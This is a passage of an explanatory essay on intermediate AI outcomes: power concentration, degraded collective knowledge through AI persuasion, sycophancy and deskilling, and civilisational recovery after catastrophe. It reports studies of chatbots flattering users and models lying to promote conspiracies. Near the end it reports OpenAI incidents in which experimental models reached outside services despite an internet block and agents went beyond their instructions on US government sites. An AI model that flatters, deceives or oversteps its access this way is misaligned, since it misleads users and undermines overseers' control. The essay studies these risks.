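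Secure rulers might also have less reason to be cruel. Dictators jail critics partly because they fear losing power, and a ruler who could not lose power would not need censorship or torture to keep it. A very wealthy ruler could also easily afford to give everyone a comfortable life. Hadshar considers these arguments plausible but not very compelling, since a ruler may also act out of spite or fanaticism. A ruler who could not lose power would also lose the main reason to show restraint.

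Concentrated power could reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitor pressing it to neglect safety, a single world power would have no equal to fight, and fewer people would be able to use AI to make biological weapons. But these benefits would come only after one group had won, and until then the prospect of permanent rule could push rivals to take greater risks. Regulation and international agreements could reduce many of the same dangers without putting anyone permanently in charge.

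### Whether it helps to have many rulers

Even a kind ruling group might miss most of what the future could offer, because few people would be shaping it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses models to estimate that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future would be between 10,000 and a million, if they differed from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

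One model has three types of powerholder. "Easygoers" care mainly about resources near home. "Bodhisattvas" have sound values and want to use distant galaxies to do as much good as possible. "Rivals" want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes. If a group contains B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves a share B/(B + R) of its possible value, and close to nothing if the group has neither. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. Since the two are equally common, the expected value for a group of N people is half the chance that it contains at least one of either:

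½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ).

In expectation, a group of 25 people would achieve about 0.25 per cent of the possible value, a group of 10,000 about 43 per cent, and a group of 100,000 almost 50 per cent. Adding more people beyond that would make little difference. These figures depend on how rare bodhisattvas are, which the essay estimates at between one person in four and one in a million. If one person in four is a bodhisattva, a single ruler would have a fair chance of being one.

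A larger group can also pay for things that each member values only slightly. Suppose each person values a unit of spending on a shared moral goal at m and a unit spent on their own projects at 1. If N people agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up 1 and gains m × N, so the deal is worthwhile when N is at least 1/m. If m is one-thousandth, the deal requires 1,000 people. Disagreement may also help people think better. Several rulers with different beliefs might challenge each other if they talked, whereas a lone dictator could live among flatterers and obedient AIs.

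The case against diversity is that a large group is more likely to include someone dangerous. One powerholder might threaten to destroy everything to win concessions. If the rate of these "destroyers" is somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, then in the model, adding people helps only until the group reaches about 10,000. Larger groups may also find it harder to coordinate and avoid conflict.

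The numbers are guesses, and the models suit people who think that most of the future's value lies in distant galaxies. The models are still useful as a warning about coups, because twenty-five people who seized power together would probably share a background and an ideology, and so could have little more diversity than one person. The essay favours more diversity than the models suggest, because of considerations outside them.

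### Three test cases

Suppose a benevolent dictator controls the world's AI and gives everyone safety, wealth and personal freedom. As with a comfortable life under AI rule, how well this outcome scores depends on whether value has an upper limit and, if not, on what the ruler does with the rest of the universe. People would also depend on one person's moral beliefs. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans had become permanent policy, and many Victorians thought of themselves as benevolent. A dictator who soon returned power would avoid most of this danger, because the disempowerment would not be permanent.

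A prosperous oligarchy could be harder to recognise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what information people see. Whether this meets Stead and Hobbs's definition depends on whether voters could elect a government able to take control of the AI systems away from the oligarchs. If they could, the arrangement would be seriously unequal but reversible. If the AI systems, the police and the courts would ignore such a government, elections would have little effect, and everyone's income would depend solely on the oligarchs' generosity.

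Definitions differ on whether rule by a small group would include a democracy that outgrew all other countries and made the world's important decisions while its own elections remained free. Stead and Hobbs's definition could cover this case, since a country can be an actor and most of humanity would have lost its say. But hundreds of millions of voters would hold power, far more than the 25 people in nonplus's estimate or the million at the top of Forethought's range. These voters might share assumptions that much of the world rejects, but they could argue, change their minds and extend the vote to others. Extending the vote early would be safest, because a coup in that country could give whoever led it control of the whole world.

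## Degraded collective knowledge and judgement

Degraded collective knowledge is a lasting fall in a society's ability to find and correct its errors. A society can correct its mistakes even when many people are mistaken, because some of its members run experiments, audit accounts, report scandals or vote a failing government out. A fall in this ability differs from a rise in false beliefs, which may be temporary, and it can happen while most people's beliefs are true. If everyone took accurate answers from one AI system and nobody could check them, people might be right about more things than ever, but any errors the system made would go uncorrected.

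*Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, treats a society's ability to check information as a public good. Everyone benefits from living among people who can examine what AI produces, train the next generation and catch errors in shared knowledge. Someone who lets AI do their thinking bears only part of the harm from losing that ability, so people in the model rely on AI more than is good for them collectively.

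### An end state or a cause of others

Degraded knowledge can lead to other middle outcomes, and an imagined case suggests that it can also be an end state.

Suppose that a rich society depends on the work of billions of digital minds that suffer, and that most citizens believe these minds feel nothing. If independent researchers can examine the minds and critics can publish the results, the mistake might last for decades but probably not forever. The society is unlikely to correct it if citizens consult AI assistants that tell them what they would like to hear, and the few people able to examine the minds rely on tools from the companies that sell the minds. This could happen even if nobody has seized power and elections work perfectly.

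Practical errors are easier to catch than moral ones. False beliefs about crops or bridges lead to famines and collapses, which force people to reconsider, but a moral mistake may not harm the people who make it. The citizens could live as well as those in a common-sense utopia while the suffering of the digital minds made the value of the whole future negative.

### Persuasion at scale

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI's persuasive power, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched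 them for about eight paid hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

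In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when it made more false claims. For collective knowledge, this weak sensitivity to accuracy matters more than the size of the effect, because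 a society corrects its errors only if good arguments tend to be more persuasive than bad ones.

AI's effect on attitudes had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

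Persuasion by chatbot also requires people to agree to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate.

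*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more in experiments across four countries. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of comparable influence outside experiments, although political campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the technology. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that American campaigns have begun using AI text messages to collect voters' views and sometimes to try to change them.

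All these experiments measure changes in individuals. If rival campaigns used equally good AI, their effects on an election might largely cancel out, but voters would still face far more claims than they could check. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies supplying the AI could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Flattery

An AI system can also damage people's judgement by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some studies measure it as agreement with factual errors, and others as support for a user's political views or conduct in a quarrel.

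In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of these cases.

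Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Companies that train AI on users' immediate reactions therefore have a commercial reason to keep the flattery, so a fault in private conversations could spread through society.

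*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a woman is trying to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers. She thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and tells a chatbot that she favours the narrower rule. The chatbot then shows her two sets of even numbers rising by two. If one in ten sets of even numbers rises by two, each example should multiply her odds in favour of the narrower rule by ten, bringing them to 100 to 1. Her reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked the sets at random from those that fit the true rule. But if it picked them to match her guess, she would have seen the same sets whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence for either rule.

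In general, let d₀ be the evidence a person starts with, h a possible explanation, and d₁ an example that the chatbot picks to fit whichever explanation the person proposes. Then, averaged over many users,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The population's beliefs stay where they were, while each user who keeps receiving such examples becomes more certain.

Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to discover a rule, which was "all even numbers". The rule was found by 5.9 per cent of those using a default chatbot, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples. Among people shown examples chosen to confirm their guesses, 8.4 per cent found it, compared with 14.1 per cent of those shown examples chosen to contradict them, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that unbiased examples help than that confirmation in particular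 does harm.

### Lost skills and thinner sources

People who use AI instead of practising may become worse at checking it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these last problems, against 74 per cent for the others. But the rules for excluding participants may have left weaker ones in the AI group. A second experiment with 585 people corrected this and found a smaller gap, 71 against 77 per cent.

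People who asked the AI for answers outright did worst, solving 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference. Payment also did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying once the help disappeared.

Evidence from experienced professionals is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for precancerous growths during colonoscopies fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI use became routine. The study compared the periods before and after this change without a randomised control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

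The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Among less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, and was 36.3 per cent after the AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no different from the rate before AI. Experienced doctors' results barely changed. However, each doctor used the AI for only 69 to 312 examinations, and all of them had learned the procedure without it. The trial therefore did not test whether doctors who train with AI acquire the same skill. If they do not, the profession could lose the skill even if no current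 member forgets it.

Reliance on AI can also reduce what people contribute to shared sources. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. This evidence is unusually relevant because it concerns a community and not just its members. Still, some of the missing posts may have been repeated questions whose loss did no harm.

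### The same adviser for everyone

AI can make a group worse at avoiding mistakes even while making each member better informed. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all instead follow one AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person is right much more often, but the majority is wrong about five times as often. There would also be no dissenters to alert the group to a possible mistake.

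Real voters' errors are never fully independent, since people share newspapers, teachers and prejudices, but the example still shows why the number of separate sources matters as well as their quality. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which AI pools information and influences what people learn. In the model, local systems that train on nearby or specialised information improve learning in every environment considered. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. A system that updates too quickly cannot reliably help across a broad range of environments, however its designers weight the training data.

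Current chatbots share some biases but are not identical. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average, but that models differ even within the same family, and a single model's lean varies by issue. This slight shared lean falls far short of central control, but a government or company could come closer to it by steering the few systems that most people use. Users might not notice the change, because each would see the answers privately.

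### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines whether helpful AI could destroy the shared knowledge it needs to be useful. The model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how diseases work, is available to a whole community. Specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms, and is worthless without general knowledge.

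People learn mainly to solve their own problems, but their learning also adds a little to general knowledge. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to put into learning. AI gives them advice specific to their problems, so they have less reason to learn. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, L what the current generation's learning adds to it, and D the rate at which the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. The next generation's stock is

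1 / (D + 1/(X + L)).

When the stock of general knowledge (X) is 4, learning (L) is 1 and D is 0.05, the stock stays at 4. If good AI advice halves people's learning, the stock falls to about 3.67. General knowledge makes specific knowledge more useful, so this fall gives the next generation even less reason to learn.

Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists measure as an elasticity. At an elasticity of 4, a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4 per cent. When the stock of knowledge, X, is very small, the learning needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the learning people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X then halves, the learning needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, the learning people choose falls only to a half, so the stock recovers.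 With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI advice lowers the stock of knowledge but does not create a trap. When it is above 4, a community whose knowledge falls below a tipping point drifts towards having no general knowledge. More accurate AI raises this tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community's knowledge collapses, however much it knew at the start. Welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of AI advice at first and later falls. Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

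An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, since a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning would have to reduce effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues note that effort responds less where institutions set a minimum, as in medical training. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are identical and their generations don't overlap. In real societies, older people can pass on what they know, and some people study a subject because they enjoy it, even if AI has made the effort unprofitable.

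AI also contributes to general knowledge, for instance by helping scientists design proteins. In an extension of their model that includes AI-generated data, Acemoglu and colleagues find that if this data is an imperfect substitute for human learning, knowledge can still collapse, but to a low level instead of zero. If AI could discover everything that people would have discovered, the stock of knowledge need not shrink. People might still be unable to check it, which is a different loss from the one in the model.

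### Evidence that AI improves beliefs

The abilities that make AI persuasive can also correct errors. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which AI disputed people's conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief by about 12 points. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced it much less. Conversations half as long, with a third fewer claims, worked about as well, so a large amount of information may be unnecessary when the facts address what a person actually believes.

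In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief, depending on which side they were told to argue, and people trusted AI more after it had promoted the conspiracy than after it had debunked it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing models to use only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to mislead. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Debunking also improved the practice social media posts that people wrote, while promotion had little effect on them.

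People's reluctance to argue with a machine makes them easier both to correct and to mislead. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* also cites preliminary evidence that hearing an opposing view from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards the other side, which might help divided groups deliberate.

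AI can help institutions catch their own errors. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 participants. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. But access to accurate AI did not always help. In a trial of harder diagnostic reasoning, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, although the model alone scored 92 per cent.

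Good advice may also leave people no better able to judge the next piece of advice. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The conversation changed how people's expectations affected their spending but did little to change their understanding of economic concepts. A five-minute chat is a weak test of teaching, but the result shows how AI can guide decisions without making people more knowledgeable.

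### What would make the damage permanent

No experiment has compared whole societies with and without AI, so the case for lasting collective damage depends on modelling and on effects seen in individuals or single institutions. Those effects often fade or respond to correction. Persuasion could do permanent harm only if it continued or changed institutions while it lasted.

In the model of knowledge collapse, accurate AI raises the tipping point below which a community keeps losing knowledge. A community that has fallen below it may therefore be able to recover by giving up AI advice for a while. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap on AI accuracy. But if the amount people learn depends strongly enough on the reward for learning, there is a lower tipping point even without AI, and a community that had fallen below that one would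 keep losing knowledge after a ban.

Outside the model, people could relearn from books, archives or another country. Recovery would be much harder if the last people with a skill had died, if nobody could tell reliable records from fabricated ones, or if every country had relied on the same few AI systems. Rulers who controlled what people could read might also deliberately prevent recovery.

A society must notice an error before it can use any of these remedies. Programmers whose software kept failing would know that they had lost a skill and could pay someone to teach it. The citizens who depend on suffering digital minds would encounter no such failure, and foreigners who used the same assistants might see nothing wrong either.

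## Catastrophes from which civilisation recovers

Everyone would notice a disaster that killed a billion people and shut down most of the world's power grids, whereas a society can lose its judgement without noticing. Survivors of such a disaster might still disagree later about whether civilisation had recovered.

Suppose an attack using AI kills a third of humanity and stops most industry. Eighty years later, the population has recovered and factories produce more than ever. But the emergency government that organised the rebuilding has never given up its powers, and its AI systems prevent anyone from removing it, so the world may have lost its freedom permanently.

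### What has to return

"Recovery" can refer to the return of several different things, and any of them can come back without the others.

| What returns | Sign of recovery | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Population | As many people are alive as before | Industry, if most people farm by hand |
| Technology | Industry and science reach their old level | Free institutions |
| Institutions | Courts, markets and elections work again | Influence, if AI systems make the important decisions |
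| Human control | People can direct civilisation and change how it is run | The values of the earlier society |
| Direction of history | The future looks as promising as it did before | The people who died |

For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery does not require survivors to recreate today's institutions or technology. They distinguish slow recovery, which may take centuries, from permanent loss. A society that is still poor 200 years after a disaster has not recovered by then, but anyone who says it never will must give a reason, such as a ruined climate.

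Collapse has several meanings too. Joseph Tainter, whose work Roman describes in *Theories and Models*, defines it as a large and rapid loss of social and political complexity. An empire that breaks up has collapsed in this sense even if its former subjects pay less tax and live better. Luisa Rodriguez uses a much stricter definition, which requires nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water, transport and government, to stop working at the same time for more than six months.

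### Separating prevention from recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a disaster from the chance of recovering from it. Let p be the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Let Q be the probability that, if this happens, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of a catastrophe accompanied by at least one of these permanent outcomes is

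p × (1 − Q).

If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and civilisation would have an 80 per cent chance of recovering from it, the chance of a catastrophe without recovery is 2 per cent. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would reduce this to 1 per cent, and so would raising the chance of recovery to 90 per cent. The two improvements would not be equally good for the people alive at the time, however. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, halving its probability would save 50 million lives in expectation, while improving the prospects for rebuilding might save few of them.

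Q is a demanding standard because humanity has to avoid all three permanent outcomes. If survivors have a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding an industrial civilisation, but AI systems end up in permanent control of it in half of those cases, Q is only about 48 per cent.

Q can also fall while the world becomes safer. Suppose the original 10 per cent consists of an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe with recovery and a 2 per cent chance of one without. A safety programme cuts these to 2 and 1 per cent. The risk of a catastrophe without recovery has halved, but Q has dropped from 80 to 67 per cent because the programme cut the risk of recoverable catastrophes even more. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise against judging a policy by Q alone. Their formula also leaves out permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe.

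### Whether survivors would die out

Rodriguez estimated how likely a collapse would be to cause human extinction within about a generation, using three imagined catastrophes.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
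| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a more severe nuclear winter, perhaps with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In all three cases, survivors could live for a while on the food and goods left behind. Rodriguez expects this "grace period" to last one to ten years in the mildest case, which would give people time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Many people already know how to farm, since one to two billion are probably subsistence farmers today.

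Survivors' skills matter more than their strength or equipment. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But a small group that can feed itself may be enough to repopulate the world. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people and notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

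Survivors would also live in many separate places. Suppose eight million people remain, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45 per cent, but Rodriguez doubts that a group of 100,000 would have a 99 per cent chance of dying out. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

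The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A drought in one valley fits that assumption, but a long-lasting pandemic or a worldwide failure of harvests could threaten every group at once. Rodriguez also sets aside the possibility of a second catastrophe, and of centuries of stagnation that eventually end in extinction.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

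In a separate draft on technological recovery, Rodriguez considers a pessimistic case in which people lose both industry and farming. The draft draws heavily on research by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, and on conversations with him and with Haydn Belfield. Belfield's chapter, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", is in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, whose contributors look for lessons in the fall of earlier civilisations. Applying those lessons requires some care, because past collapses were regional and survivors could often learn from their neighbours.

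Farming would probably return if the climate allowed it. People invented agriculture independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Survivors would have seed vaults, and could fertilise their fields with wood ash, manure and crushed bones. Rodriguez, following Dartnell, argues that with some chemistry and metalworking, each farmer could support five other people, as farmers did after the British agricultural revolution.

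Industry is less certain because the industrial revolution has happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China came close to one, in which case Britain's success was not especially lucky. Others think the industrial revolution required an unusual combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez guesses that, if history were rerun many times, industry would appear between 500 and 30,000 years after farming in 90 per cent of cases. A more pessimistic version of the model gives an average of 90,000 years.

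Survivors would inherit books, screws, vehicles and engines to take apart, but less of the easily reached coal and metal than their ancestors had. Rodriguez estimates that they could rebuild in 100 to 3,700 years, or in 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. She puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent.

That confidence comes mainly from comparing the time needed to rebuild with the rate of natural extinction, which Rodriguez takes to be 1 in 870,000 per year. At this rate, the risk of natural extinction during a 10,000-year recovery is only about 1.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that survivors will eventually rebuild, which is the point in dispute. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and warned when she published it that parts were probably substantially wrong. She now considers permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, chiefly because extreme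 warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

### How AI disasters differ

The AI systems that caused a disaster may still be running when rebuilding begins, whereas an earthquake is over by then. Switching off one system may not help if copies are running in other countries, or if people and software have already acted on its output.

The argument from separate groups is also weaker if AI systems keep attacking people. Distance protects groups less from an adversary with satellites and drones than from a local famine. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the systems would find and kill every surviving group, the chance of extinction is at least 20 per cent, whether there are eight groups or 800.

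People may also depend on dangerous systems too heavily to shut them down, as with gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that backups, human expertise and practised procedures can make shutdown less disruptive, but only if they do not rely on the system that has failed. An emergency radio network, for example, is little use if it needs power from a grid that the same AI controls.

Failures can also hinder their own repair. If communications go down, engineers may have spare parts and know how to fit them but not know where to send them, which delays repairs and keeps communications down for longer. David Manheim suggests in *Systemic Existential Risk* that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that such fragility may be inevitable. Rodriguez is more optimistic. She thinks that if half the population died, the four billion survivors could keep critical systems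 running in at least some regions, although one expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working. The survivors would need people who know how to run those systems, and there may be fewer of them after a generation of automation.

AI might also make recovery much faster. Rodriguez expects rebuilding to become harder once everyone who remembers how the old systems worked has died. A language model on a surviving computer could preserve some of that knowledge and teach it to people who had never seen a power station. It could diagnose a crop disease or help a village make sulphuric acid for fertiliser, when instructions in a book might be hard to find or follow.

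This help would last only as long as the hardware did, because advanced chips are among the hardest products to make. Survivors would benefit from using their remaining computers early to train people and print instructions. If enough data centres and robots survived, AI could do most of the rebuilding, perhaps within decades. That would be the quickest way to restore technology, but it might leave people dependent on systems they could not replace.

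### Whether recovered losses matter in the long run

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of even 99 per cent of people, because it would prevent all future generations from existing. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* presents this as a reason to care whether survivors could rebuild. On this view, a disaster followed by full recovery does little harm in the long run. If civilisation could last 100 million years, a delay of 3,700 years would be less than 0.004 per cent of that time.

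The argument says nothing against preventing such a disaster for the sake of the people it would kill. It also assumes that the rebuilt civilisation has prospects as good as those of the old one. Let V be the expected value of the future without the disaster, r the chance of recovery, and W the expected value of the future after recovery. If failure to recover is worth nothing, the disaster reduces expected value by

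V − r × W.

Suppose the expected value of the future without a disaster, V, is 0.6, and the chance of recovering from one, r, is 97 per cent. If the expected value after recovery, W, is also 0.6, the disaster reduces expected value by 0.018. If W is 0.5, the loss is 0.115. If W is 0.7, the disaster raises expected value by 0.079, despite all the deaths. A moderate change in W can therefore affect expected value more than the 3 per cent chance that civilisation never recovers.

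Europe regained its population after the Black Death, but it may not have returned to its earlier course. The plague killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans. Rodriguez reports an argument that survivors had up to twice the resources they had before, and that scarce labour raised wages. Some historians argue that high wages and cheap energy later encouraged inventors to replace workers with machines, which helped bring about the industrial revolution.

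An AI disaster might not benefit workers in the same way. If machines could replace the dead, labour would not become scarce, so survivors would gain little bargaining power. The machines' owners might gain instead. Rodriguez also suggests that modern values could disappear if recovery took longer than a human lifetime, though she found values much harder to assess than tools or crops.

A recovered civilisation may also be more likely to collapse again. It might have weaker institutions, a worse climate or a grievance that leads to war. Even if each recovery has a 97 per cent chance of success, the chance of recovering from ten collapses in a row is only about 74 per cent.

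People who give little weight to catastrophes from which civilisation recovers can reply that the lasting effects on government and values are hard to predict and may fade. A harsh government set up after a disaster could fall within a century, and later generations could rediscover lost values. This reply is strongest when societies have a long time to repair the damage, as medieval Europe did after the plague. But if a disaster came shortly before AI made it possible to lock in a government or a set of values, whoever was in charge could make its effects permanent.

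### Disasters as warnings

A limited disaster could improve the future if it led people to prevent a larger one. For that to happen, people would have to notice the disaster, identify its cause, and still have the power to act. They would also have to fix the underlying problem, not just the particular fault that revealed it.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on new models, citing a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

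OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that experimental models had reached outside services despite a block on internet access. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that these incidents did not appear to expose non-public information, but that OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

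OpenAI changed its procedures as well as stopping work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk. By November, it was training models without internet access and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

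These responses are good evidence that a developer can stop valuable work after a small failure and change how it operates within weeks, but weaker evidence that the changes will work. Condon counts the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expects to pause again as AI develops and new problems appear. More pauses could mean the safeguards keep failing, or that the company has become better at spotting trouble and more willing to stop.

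Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that the company seems to have known about another incident for many months before it became public. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, argues that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. A less cautious firm, or one closer to bankruptcy, might have chosen differently.

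Governments reacted less decisively. One company paused after the incidents, but its government did not require others to do so. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. But Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

Recovering from a large disaster would require different abilities. OpenAI could stop training without cutting off anyone's electricity or medical care, and its engineers had working offices, communications and computers to investigate with. A 35-second halt is useful when a company controls the machines involved, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere, bring back people who had died or restart a power grid.

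A long record of small corrections would not prove that every failure can be corrected either. If one failure in 50 were uncorrectable, developers would still have more than a one-in-three chance of correcting 50 in a row, and might reasonably take their success as proof that the system worked. Warnings about AI agents that break rules also provide little evidence about dangers in which every system does what its owner wants, such as gradual disempowerment or a coup.

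A serious enough disaster might persuade reluctant governments to put all advanced AI under a single emergency authority. That authority could prevent a second disaster, but it might never give up its powers.

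## How likely forecasters think the middle outcomes are

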